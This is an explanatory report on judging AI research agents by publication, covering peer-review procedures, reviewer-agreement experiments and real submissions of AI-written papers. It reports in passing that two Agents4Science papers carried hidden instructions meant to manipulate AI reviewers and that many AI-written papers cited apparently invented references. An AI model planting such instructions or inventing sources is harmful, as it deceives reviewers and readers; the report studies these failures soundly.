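# Testing whether AI can produce publishable research: benchmarks, reviewers and the use of publication venue as a measure

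## What does it mean to test whether an AI can produce publishable research?

A research agent is an AI system that carries out a research project and writes the paper, with little or no human help. Such systems have existed since 2024, mostly in machine learning and other fields where experiments can run entirely on a computer. Their output is hard to judge because a question that nobody has answered yet has no answer key, as Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Into the Unknown*. Many evaluators therefore ask whether a journal or conference would publish the work, which is the standard scientists apply to each other.

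### From idea to manuscript

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a well-known research agent. It consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a sequence of steps. A user names a subfield of machine learning. The model proposes research directions, each with a title, a rationale and an experimental plan, and searches a database of papers to drop ideas too close to existing work. Then it writes code and runs experiments, trying several versions at once and carrying the best one forward through four stages: a first working version, the tuning of settings, the planned study, and ablations, which are reruns with one component removed to see what it contributed. The model keeps notes throughout. It uses these and the plots to fill in a blank conference template section by section,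 looking up papers to cite as it writes. Finally, an AI reviewer (an AI system that reads a paper and returns scores, criticisms or a verdict) grades the manuscript.

Newer agents can manage with far less structure. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of ordinary coding agents a statement of scope, a folder of papers, computing tools and an instruction not to stop. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, drafts and formal proofs that Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate would take them months to review.

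Producing a paper can cost very little. In *AI for Auto-Research*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) put the cost of The AI Scientist at roughly $15 a paper and report that another system, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours. More ambitious runs cost more. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an average of about $3,800 per problem for ScientistTwo, a pipeline from Google. In either case, careful expert reading is now often harder to get than the paper itself. The agent writes each paper from code, data, logs and outputs, known as research artifacts, which a grader may or may not examine.

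### How a paper gets accepted

A venue is the journal, conference or workshop that accepts or rejects a paper. Most venues decide by peer review, in which other researchers in the field read the paper and advise on it. In computer science, the most prestigious venues are conferences. One of the largest is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which explains its review process step by step in a handbook for authors and reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026).

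The organisers can reject a paper without sending it to referees, a step called desk rejection, if the main text exceeds nine pages, if it reveals who wrote it, or if the same work is under review elsewhere. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) judged that NeurIPS would have desk-rejected both of the agent-written papers in their main experiment because the text ran onto a tenth page.

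The remaining papers go to referees, and neither referees nor authors learn each other's names. Each referee rates quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, and gives an overall score from 1 to 6. A 6 means a technically flawless paper with groundbreaking impact, and a 5 means a solid paper of high potential value to at least one area of AI. A 4 is a borderline accept and a 3 is a borderline reject. A 2 might go to a paper with technical flaws or weak evaluation, and a 1 to a paper whose results are already well known. Referees also rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code and data as supplementary material, but does not require referees to read it. Much conference reviewing is therefore manuscript-only review, in which the referee sees the paper but not the research artifacts.

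An area chair, a researcher responsible for a batch of papers, then reads the reviews and tells the authors what would have to change for the paper to get in. The authors may report new results in their reply, but they may not send a revised paper. After a discussion with the reviewers, the area chair writes up a decision and goes through it with a senior area chair. NeurIPS tells area chairs to pay more attention to the reviewers' comments than to their scores, and area chairs can overrule even unanimous reviewers if they justify it at length.

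Economics journals work differently, and revision plays a larger part. Under the American Economic Review's *Editorial Policy*, a coeditor handles each paper and may return it without consulting referees if it seems unlikely to meet the journal's standard or too narrow for its readers. Desk rejection there is therefore a judgement of merit, whereas at NeurIPS it is mostly for breaking rules. Referees see the authors' names. A promising paper gets a "revise and resubmit", which means the authors rework it, often over months, and send it back. Once the coeditor has conditionally accepted it, a data editor checks that it follows the journal's rules on data and code. The American Economic Association, which publishes the journal, has also started using an AI tool for technical checks on papers at or near the revision stage, according to its *Member Announcement*.

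### Workshops, conferences, journals and tiers

A workshop is a small meeting on one theme, often attached to a large conference, and its standard for accepting papers is lower than the conference's. NeurIPS (2026) describes workshop submissions in its reviewing guidelines as work in which ideas may be only partly supported or still in progress. Acceptance at many workshops does not count as formal publication, and authors can submit the same work to a main conference later. Yamada and colleagues submitted their agent's papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading machine-learning conference. They report an acceptance rate of 70% for the workshop and 32% for the main conference.

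An acceptance rate depends on which submissions are counted. ICLR (2026) reports a rate of 27.4% for its 2026 conference, or 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions. But thousands of authors withdrew before a decision, and 39% of the 13,763 papers that reached one were accepted. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives 24.5% for that year's main track, or 5,290 of 21,575 papers. Leading economics journals accept a much smaller share. Gentzkow's *Report of the Editor* (2024) records that *AER: Insights*, a sister journal of the American Economic Review for short papers, accepts about 5% of submissions and rejected roughly half without review in 2024. A rate also depends on who chooses to submit, so 5% in one field and 25% in another do not show that the first field's standard is five times as high.

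A journal tier is a band of journals ranked by prestige. Economists commonly put five general-interest journals, including the American Economic Review, in the top tier. Below them are the leading journals of single fields, such as labour economics or economic theory, and then less selective journals. Machine learning conferences are ranked in much the same way. MyHuiban's *Conference Information*, a listing site, shows NeurIPS rated A by the China Computer Federation and A1 by Qualis, a Brazilian ranking. The field also has journals, which take papers all year round, and NeurIPS (2026) invites researchers with papers in three of them to present at the conference.

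Venue tiers give someone testing an AI a finer scale than accept or reject. A grader can say that a paper belongs in a decent field journal but not in a top one. But a tier describes a venue, so a grader who assigns one to an unpublished manuscript is predicting where it would be published.

### Three families of test

In the simplest tests, a program computes the score. MLE-bench, for example, tests agents on 75 machine-learning competitions, and RE-Bench tests them on seven research-engineering problems. These tests are objective, inexpensive and repeatable, but they don't measure abilities that a program can't score, such as choosing a good question or recognising that an approach has failed.

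Other teams submit AI-written papers to a real venue under blind review, where the referee does not know who or what wrote the paper. The AI Scientist was tested this way at the ICLR workshop. Neither NeurIPS nor the American Economic Review accepts an AI system as an author, so such a test needs the organisers' cooperation or a person willing to be named as the author. Blind review holds an AI system to the same standard as human authors, but an acceptance does not show how many other attempts failed or whether anyone checked the findings.

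The third family is purpose-built tests, in which the evaluators choose both the questions and the graders. In a shadow evaluation, an agent gets the question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors grade its answer. Lee and colleagues instead asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-up studies to their own papers that would merit publication if done well. They then wrote the scientists' conditions into a checklist and had an AI model apply it. Other tests give an AI reviewer a conference review form. Graders in purpose-built tests can examine a paper and its artifacts closely, but experts have time for only a few papers and may know that a machine wrote them, while AI graders make errors of their own. The scores are also hard to interpret without a human baseline, meaning human-written papers graded by the same procedure.

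### Why forecasters care

Many forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves, so that each generation of models speeds up work on the next. Kirgis and colleagues describe a mechanism that many of these forecasts rely on, in which researchers hand whole projects to agents and keep the results that advance their own work. Automatically scored tasks cannot test this directly, because someone has already chosen the problem and the measure of success. Requiring a complete, publishable paper is a more direct test.

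Publishability is still an imperfect proxy for how much AI can speed up AI development. Kirgis and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much of frontier development needs open-ended research and how much consists of improving well-specified metrics. If it is mostly the latter, agents could greatly speed up a laboratory's work without ever writing a publishable paper, and failures in publication tests would be weak evidence against forecasts of fast progress. Success can also mislead, since a workshop may accept a modest result that is of no use to any laboratory.

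Results also go out of date quickly. Gusev and Bernal Neira treat a failure as evidence about one model on one date. They cite scores of 10% for Claude Opus 4.8, 22% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 53% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 65% for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research workflows. Kirgis and colleagues tested only the two lowest-scoring of these four models.

### What "publishable" can mean

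"Publishable" can mean that a reviewer would accept a paper, that its findings are correct, or that they are worth knowing. People tend to use the word as if a paper that meets one of these standards meets them all. The NeurIPS review form partly separates them, with soundness under "quality" and value under "significance" and "originality". In an example from the guidelines, a paper could rigorously prove that a linear classifier cannot separate a nonlinear boundary, which is an important fact, but the paper would not be original because readers already know it.

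An AI system can produce far more correct results than results worth knowing. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 project in which an AI system went through 700 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Of 200 graded candidate solutions, 63 were correct and 13 were meaningful. Accepted papers can also be incorrect, and this was true long before AI wrote papers. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a large replication project in psychology that reproduced only 36% of the results it tested.

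AI reviewers draw similar distinctions. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder reviewed five papers by a research agent. On a five-point scale, they gave average marks of 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness and 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. Gemini judged all five good enough for a workshop but none clearly good enough for a main conference, and Muse ruled out a main conference for all five. So whether most of these papers or none of them could be called publishable depends on the venue. The reviewers had the manuscripts and web search but no research artifacts, so their marks for correctness measure how sound the papers looked.

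Lee and colleagues grade papers separately on integrity (no invented or untraceable claims), completeness (everything needed for grading is there) and sufficiency (the work meets the scientist's conditions for success). Nine agents wrote 135 papers. None passed on all three criteria, and 114 failed on integrity. GPT-6 Astra did best on integrity, with 11 of its 15 papers passing, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 4. The other agents had none. The standard is strict, since a paper that fails one checklist item fails the whole criterion. GPT-6 Astra also graded all the papers, including its own. A paper that passes on integrity can still be wrong, because the criterion doesn't quite measure correctness.

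### Reliability and validity

Two terms from measurement theory help in judging all of these tests. Reliability is how closely repeated judgements of the same thing agree, and validity is how well a measure captures what it is meant to measure. A kitchen scale is reliable because it gives nearly the same reading if you weigh a novel ten times, but the weight has almost no validity as a measure of how good the novel is.

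Peer review is reliable to the extent that a second set of referees would reach the same decision on the same paper, and valid to the extent that the accepted papers are the better research. Poor reliability limits validity. In the standard model of test scores, if two independent scores of the same papers correlate at *r*, neither can correlate with the papers' true quality at more than √*r*. With *r* = 0.25, the limit is 0.5, however sensible the referees' criteria. Averaging over more referees raises the limit because their chance errors partly cancel, but it does not reduce any bias they all share.

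Even a highly reliable AI reviewer may not be measuring a paper's quality. It might give a paper the same score on every reading because it is scoring the fluency of the prose. Comparing its verdicts with human decisions is a natural check, but those decisions are an imperfect measure of quality, and the AI could match them closely by learning the referees' mistakes.

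## How consistently do human reviewers judge the same paper?

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS measured how much its decisions depend on which reviewers a paper gets. Each time, the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees and compared their decisions.

### The two NeurIPS experiments

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran as chairs of the 2014 conference. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random. They split the referees into two groups at random, and the area chairs by hand, to give both groups the expertise they needed. Each selected paper went through the whole process twice, and its authors replied separately to each set of reviews. Before seeing the results, Cortes guessed that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence guessed 20%.

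Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report a larger 2021 version of the 2014 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. The area chairs knew which papers had a duplicate in 2014, but nobody on the committees knew in 2021. The comparison covers the papers still under review when their authors first saw the reviews.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
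| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement rate | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share of acceptances that the other committee did not accept | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Share of rejections that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The 2014 figure is imprecise because it rests on few accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would accept between 38% and 64% of the papers the first accepted. The 2021 figures are more precise, but the disagreement rate may be too low because the table counts 118 of the 882 papers as agreements although their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) excludes these papers and finds 203 disagreements among the remaining 764,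 or 26.6%.

### The arithmetic of a flipped decision

Suppose two committees review the same papers, and each accepts a share *a* of them. They disagree on a share *d*. For every 100 papers, the committees together make 200*a* acceptances. Each paper they disagree on has exactly one acceptance, so 100*d* of those acceptances are for papers the other committee rejected. The share of acceptances that the other committee would reverse is therefore *d*/(2*a*).

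If both committees accepted papers at random with probability *a*, the first would accept a paper and the second reject it with probability *a*(1 − *a*). The reverse is equally likely, so they would disagree on a paper with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*).

In both NeurIPS experiments, the acceptance rate *a* and the disagreement rate *d* were close to 0.25, which gives a flip rate of 0.25/0.50, or one half. If decisions were made by chance, the disagreement rate would be 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375, and three-quarters of acceptances would flip. At this acceptance rate, a 25% disagreement rate and a 50% flip rate are the same result, although the first sounds much better.

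Beygelzimer and colleagues compare the actual disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. In 2021 the actual rate was 23.0% and the chance rate was 35.1%, a reduction of 35%. They calculate a reduction of 31% for 2014. On this scale, which is essentially Cohen's kappa, 0% means agreement no better than chance and 100% means perfect agreement.

The flip rate also depends heavily on how selective the venue is, even when referees agree equally well. If referees at every venue were 35% better than chance, the flip rate would be 0.65 × (1 − *a*), where *a* is the acceptance rate. That comes to about 20% at a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions and 62% at a journal that accepts 5%.

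### Evidence since 2021

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reports that submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026. Reviewing may have become less consistent as a result, but Huang knows of no direct measurement apart from the two NeurIPS experiments.

Huang therefore estimates consistency from the public scores of 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. Huang uses one statistical model to separate differences in scores due to the papers from those due to the referees, and fits a second to how scores turn into decisions. Huang then simulates two committees for each paper. For 2025, with four referees per paper, the two committees disagree on 24% of papers, and about a third of the papers accepted by one are rejected by the other. This share is lower than at NeurIPS partly because Huang leaves out withdrawn papers,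 and ICLR accepts around 40% of the rest.

These estimates probably understate disagreement somewhat. When Huang applied the method to the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, it estimated 21.9% disagreement with four referees per paper, while the actual figure was 26.6%. The gap may arise because the public scores date from after the referees had discussed the paper and moved closer together. Huang finds no robust trend over the nine years. With the number of referees held fixed, disagreement appears to rise, but about two-thirds of the rise comes from weak papers being withdrawn more often, which removes easy cases.

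Many referees now use language models, which could also affect consistency. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that randomly assigned some papers and referees to a ban on language models and others to a policy that allowed limited help. Acceptance rates under the two policies were 27.0% and 26.5%. However, the trial compared averages, so it cannot show whether two sets of referees would pick the same papers. Also, 22.5% of the referees under the ban said in a later survey that they had used a language model anyway.

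### Agreement between individual referees

Journals rarely send a paper to two committees, so researchers compare the individual referees of the same manuscript. They often report an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between papers rather than between referees. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and conference abstracts, and found an average intraclass correlation of 0.34 and an average kappa of 0.17. Agreement did not differ detectably between disciplines, or between journals that hid the authors' names and journals that didn't.

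The true level of agreement may be even lower. Larger studies reported less agreement, which Bornmann and colleagues take as a sign that small studies get published mainly when they find high agreement. A calculation that gives large studies more weight produces an average of 0.23.

Venues reduce this noise by averaging several referees' scores. If one referee has reliability *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of *k* referees a reliability of *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.34, the average of three referees has a reliability of about 0.61. Huang uses the formula to estimate the reliability of a single referee at NeurIPS 2021, where the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.586. The estimate is 0.26 if each committee had four referees, or 0.32 if it had three. Machine-learning referees therefore seem to agree with each other about as much as journal referees in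 other fields do.

Reviewers of grant applications are no more consistent. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, analysed 23,414 ratings at the Austrian Science Fund and found an intraclass correlation of 0.26. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, used a dataset of 134,991 reviews and found values between 0.18 and 0.29 at four Norwegian funders. They calculated that a funder would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2017), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, list several values near 0.2 but also two studies that found higher agreement.

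### Why referees disagree

Some referees are harsher than others, but this explains little of the disagreement. Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into a part shared by all the paper's referees, an offset for the referee's general harshness, and the referee's own opinion of that paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Half of the variation that remained after correcting for harshness came from individual opinion. Hesselberg and colleagues estimate that removing every reviewer's general leniency or strictness would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%.

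Different ideas of what makes a paper good probably matter more. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that referees weigh rigour, originality, significance and clarity differently when they combine them into one score. Even co-authors, who know the work well, ranked their joint papers differently about a third of the time in a survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues ran alongside their experiment.

Another common explanation for disagreement is that reviewers lack the relevant expertise. Kirgis and colleagues argue that growing conferences rely on automated matching, which sends papers to inexperienced referees or to people from other specialities. In the Norwegian data, however, specialists disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers. Hesselberg and colleagues suggest that experts notice more of the issues that informed people disagree on, though the experts may also have received the most complex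 applications. Better matching could therefore make reviews more accurate without making them more consistent.

Referees also check little of the technical detail. Kirgis and colleagues point out that NeurIPS asks referees to examine the core arguments but not to verify every line, and ICML 2026 did not expect them to read appendices. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw. When so few referees find an error, a paper's acceptance can depend on which referees are assigned to it.

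Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs responsible for the split decisions of 2021 to look at the other committee's reviews, and received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. When making their decisions, chairs had also marked some that could move up or down a step. Treating those near misses as agreements lowers the disagreement rate from 23.0% to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite verdicts.

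### Do referees agree more about weak papers?

Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the 2014 review process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. If so, peer review could still reliably filter out poor papers.

In 2021, a second committee confirmed 85% of rejections and only 49% of acceptances, but this difference doesn't show that weak papers are easier to judge. The committees rejected most papers, so chance alone would have confirmed 77% of rejections and 23% of acceptances. Both results were about 35% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The two chance-adjusted figures are always equal when both committees have the same acceptance rate, so their match doesn't show that weak and strong papers are equally easy to judge either.

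Moving the acceptance threshold is a better test. Beygelzimer and colleagues first raised the threshold by counting only the papers that each committee had chosen for a talk, about 3% of the total. The committees picked 29 and 25 papers and agreed on only three, which is 8% better than chance. Agreement was 25% better than chance at an acceptance rate of 16%, and 35% better at the actual rate of 23%. Lowering the threshold to accept 34% of papers did not improve it further. Referees do seem to agree less about the very best papers, although organisers also choose talks for their broad appeal. The test did not cover the weakest half of submissions.

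Cortes and Lawrence rely mainly on citations. Among the 414 papers accepted in 2014, referees' scores had almost no correlation with later citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, the correlation was higher but still weak (0.22). Accepted papers cover a narrower range of scores, which tends to lower any correlation.

Arbuzov and colleagues built a simulation, fitted to the NeurIPS experiments, that suggests a simpler explanation. The simulated referees are equally noisy for every paper, and their decisions on weak and outstanding papers are consistent only because those papers are far from the acceptance threshold. Chance mostly affects papers near the threshold. In the simulation, a paper from the bottom half of submissions has a 5% chance of acceptance, compared with 51% for a paper ranked between the top 10% and the top 25%, 74% between the top 3% and the top 10%, and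 98% in the top 0.5%. Papers are ranked by "quality", which here means whatever referees' judgements have in common, including any prejudice they all share.

### Human decisions as an answer key

Many tests of AI reviewers treat a venue's past decisions as the correct answers. A perfect score on such a test is unrealistic, because in 2021 a second committee of human experts made the same decision as the first on only 77% of papers. A reviewer that rejected every paper would also have matched about 77% of the decisions, because the committees rejected about that share of the papers.

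Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the success rates on accepted and rejected papers. A reviewer who rejects everything then scores 50%, and the second NeurIPS committee scores about 67%. Yamada and colleagues use balanced accuracy from the 2021 experiment as a human baseline for their AI reviewer.

The false acceptance rate is the share of papers a reviewer would accept among those the reference decision rejected. It was 15% for the second committee in 2021. Some of those papers may have deserved acceptance, so a false acceptance is not always the reviewer's mistake.

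The square-root limit on correlations applies to AI reviewers too. Even if an AI reviewer's scores exactly matched what referees' judgements of each paper had in common, they would correlate with one committee's average at only about 0.77, the square root of 0.586. A much higher correlation would be suspicious, since the reviews might have been in the model's training data.

A large benchmark can still compare two AI reviewers fairly well, because random errors in the reference decisions tend to cancel over thousands of papers, but they don't cancel over the handful of AI-written papers a developer might submit to a real venue. If decisions were independent and each paper from the bottom half had the simulated 5% chance of acceptance, submitting three such papers would give a 14% chance of at least one acceptance, and submitting twenty would give a 64% chance.

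## What happened when AI-written papers were sent to real conferences and journals?

In early 2025, three companies said that ICLR workshops had accepted papers written by their AI systems: Sakana AI's The AI Scientist, Intology's Zochi and Autoscience's Carl. According to TechCrunch's *Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity* (2025), only Sakana had told the conference's leaders beforehand and obtained the reviewers' consent. Several researchers publicly criticised the other two companies. Sakana's test is the best documented of the three, because Yamada and colleagues published the number of drafts behind each submission and their own criticisms of the papers.

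### The AI Scientist at an ICLR workshop

The AI Scientist has two versions. One modifies a working program that a person supplies, and the other writes its code from scratch. Sakana used the second for the workshop.

This version runs its experiments as a tree search, in which each attempt consists of a plan and a program. The system marks an attempt as buggy if the program crashes, or if a model that can read images finds unclear labels or misleading graphics in the resulting plots. It sometimes picks a buggy attempt to repair, but otherwise it extends the attempts that a language model rates as most promising. It moves on from its first working version once the code runs, and from tuning once training stabilizes on at least two datasets. The main study and the ablations continue until they use up their computing budget. A whole paper takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

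Yamada and colleagues list o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 among the system's models. Both came out after the workshop submissions, so earlier models must have produced the submitted papers.

The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", collects negative results and failures of deep learning. The team gave the system this theme and then discarded most of what it produced.

| Submitted paper | Ideas generated | Experimental attempts | Drafts written | Outcome |
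|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25 (shared pool) | 8 | 24 | Above the acceptance threshold |
| Label-noise calibration | 25 (same pool) | 6 | 7 | Below it |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below it |

People chose what to keep at every step but did not edit the papers. They kept ideas that suited the workshop and seemed feasible, then dropped experiments that had errors or did not test the idea, and finally drafts with broken citations, missing figures or the wrong length. For the pest-detection paper, they also chose real-world datasets and rewrote the instructions to steer the system towards applied topics.

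Yamada and colleagues argue that this filtering only saved money, since the system would have written the same three papers anyway. That is a fair answer if the question is whether the system can write such a paper. But without the filtering, someone would still have had to choose three of the 37 drafts or submit all of them to the workshop, and nobody knows how the other 34 would have done.

The workshop reviewed 43 papers, including these three. Referees knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. The best of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means marginally above the acceptance threshold and 7 means a good paper. This put it in the top 45% of submissions at a workshop that accepted 70%. The team had decided in advance to withdraw all three papers because the field had no agreed standards for publishing such work. The organisers said they would very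 probably have accepted the best one.

That paper tested a way to help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts. During training, the method penalised large changes between the network's representations of successive inputs. On synthetic arithmetic problems, the penalty did not improve performance and sometimes made it worse, which was the kind of negative result the workshop's organisers wanted.

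The team was harsher in its own review. It judged this paper a borderline accept for a workshop and found that none of the three met the standard of the main conference. The paper credited a well-known type of network to the wrong people. Its description could also mislead readers into thinking that the penalty applied to the network's hidden states, when it applied to the input embeddings. The referee who gave the 7 made this mistake when summarising the paper. More seriously, the team checked the code and found that about 57% of the test data also appeared in the training data. Neither of the two reviews that Yamada and colleagues reprint mentions this overlap.

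### What one success in three shows

Suppose The AI Scientist's three papers were exactly as good as the workshop's ordinary submissions, each with a 70% chance of acceptance. The chance of at least one acceptance would be 1 − 0.3³, or 97%, and the chance of one or none would be 0.3³ + 3 × 0.7 × 0.3², or 22%. Three ordinary submissions would therefore nearly always get at least one acceptance, as the system did, and its two rejections are not unusual enough to show that it is worse than the human authors.

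A much weaker system could also have produced this result. If each paper had a 10% chance of success, exactly one of three would succeed 24% of the time, compared with 19% if each had a 70% chance. With one success among three papers, the standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 1% to 91%. The test showed that the system could produce a paper that workshop referees liked, but it gives almost no information about how often the system would do so.

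### Zochi at ACL

Intology soon reported success at a more selective venue, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language technology. Its May 2025 announcement, *Zochi publishes a paper*, says that ACL accepted a paper by Zochi for its main proceedings. ACL (2025) reports 1,700 such acceptances from more than 8,300 submissions, or about 20%. It accepted another 1,392 papers for Findings, a separate and less selective publication. Zochi's paper received a score of 4 from the researcher who summarised its reviews. Intology says this score put it in the top 8.2% of submissions.

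Intology's staff gave Zochi a broad topic, ways of getting language models to break their safety rules. Zochi chose the approach, designed the method, ran the experiments and wrote the text. People made the figures, formatted citations and fixed minor errors. They checked all the results and code before submission, and wrote the reply to the reviewers without using Zochi. An earlier version of the paper had been through review at an ICLR workshop. Intology says Zochi passed peer review "independently", but the human checks and reply contributed to the paper's acceptance.

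The company submitted only one paper to ACL, so it had no rejections there to leave out. In its announcement, it did not disclose how many papers Zochi had written by then, which underlying models it used, what the work cost, or whether the referees knew that an AI system had done it.

Even so, a single submission accepted at a venue that takes 20% of papers is better evidence than one success in three at a venue that takes 70%. If ACL's reviewing resembles the NeurIPS simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, a paper ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% is about 15 times as likely to be accepted as one from the bottom half. The acceptance is therefore fairly good evidence that referees would rate this paper above most submissions, but much weaker evidence about Zochi's typical output.

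### Agents4Science

At Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, AI systems were both the main authors and the main reviewers. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) describe how they organised it in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. An AI system had to be the first author of every paper and do much of the planning, research and writing, but people could be co-authors. Papers went through a single round of review with no reply from authors, according to Agents4Science's *AI Capabilities*.

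The conference received 315 submissions, and the organisers rejected 62 of them as incomplete. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored the other 253 from 1 to 6, using the NeurIPS guidelines. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers then accepted 48 papers based on both the AI and human reviews.

The acceptance rate for complete submissions was 19%, close to that of a leading conference. But the papers competed only with other AI-led papers, with no human baseline, so the similar rates do not mean that the standards were similar.

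GPT-5 was the harshest of the three AI reviewers, with an average score of 2.3, compared with 3.0 for Claude and 4.2 for Gemini. On the papers that an expert also scored, GPT-5 and Claude differed from the expert by about one point on average, and Gemini by 2.7. In a review quoted by Bianchi and colleagues, Gemini called a paper groundbreaking and technically flawless, but the human expert suspected that its authors had reported only the favourable results. Experts never read the 174 papers that the AI reviewers screened out, so the number of good papers among them is unknown.

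Authors also reported how much of each stage of the work the AI had done. Papers in which it did at least 95% of every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of acceptances. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better papers involved more human work. That works out to an acceptance rate of about 12% for these almost fully automated papers, compared with about 21% for the rest. Only about seven of them were accepted, so the gap could easily be due to chance. And papers in which AI did more than half of every stage were almost as common among acceptances (55.3%) as among submissions (56.7%).

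Many of the papers had basic faults. An automated check using web search flagged at least one reference as possibly invented in 142 of the 253 papers, although such a search can miss real sources. Two papers contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the organisers accepted neither. Human reviewers found some papers technically correct but uncreative. They were more positive about others, including a simulation of job markets that an economics professor called really interesting and well supported.

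### The arithmetic of repeated submission

If each paper has a chance *p* of acceptance and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one acceptance among *n* papers is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 5% chance per paper, 14 papers give a better-than-even chance of at least one acceptance, and 59 give a 95% chance.

Papers from one system often share the same weaknesses, so their results are not fully independent. Suppose a system is equally likely to produce papers that all have no chance of acceptance or papers that each have a 10% chance. The average chance per paper is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of twenty is accepted falls to 44%, from 64% if the results were independent. Submitting twenty papers still gives a much higher chance of an acceptance than submitting one.

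The same calculation applies across companies. If ten companies each submit one paper with a 5% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one is accepted is about 40%. If only the successful companies announce their results, the public sees a perfect record, even if each company truthfully reports that it submitted a single paper.

A report of an acceptance is hard to interpret without the number of rejections. One acceptance from twenty submissions is a very different result from one acceptance from a single submission, even if the accepted paper is the same. The count should include earlier rejections of that paper at other venues, because a paper with an independent 20% chance at each of five venues has a 67% chance of getting into at least one.

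Human selection matters for a similar reason. If the quality of 24 drafts followed a bell curve and a person could always spot the best, that draft would on average be almost two standard deviations better than the typical one. Sakana probably gained much less from selection, because its 24 drafts came from the same experiment and its staff looked mainly for errors and poor formatting. But someone who picks drafts for their scientific promise supplies some of the judgement that the test is meant to measure in the AI.

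Human work on the paper itself should be disclosed in the same way. Yamada and colleagues say that people wrote the related-work section of Carl's papers and edited other sections. They also say the papers went to a track for very short papers with a lower standard, where reviewers on average recommended rejection. Several of them work for Sakana, which competes with Carl's developer, but the example shows how much human work can go unmentioned when a paper is credited to AI.

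The average cost of an accepted paper is the cost of producing each paper divided by the acceptance rate. At $15 a paper, roughly the cost of the simpler version of The AI Scientist, and a 5% acceptance rate, an accepted paper would cost $300 on average. At the same acceptance rate and the $3,800 per problem reported for ScientistTwo, it would cost $76,000. A developer with the cheaper system could afford to keep submitting weak papers, and most of the burden would fall on the venues. With four referees per paper, each acceptance would take an average of 80 reviews.

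Agents4Science shows that full disclosure of submissions is feasible. Its *Paper Submissions* lists every paper submitted, including the rejected ones, with its AI and human scores and the authors' account of how much the AI did. The list does not include how many drafts each team wrote before choosing what to submit.

### Undeclared AI papers and the venues' rules

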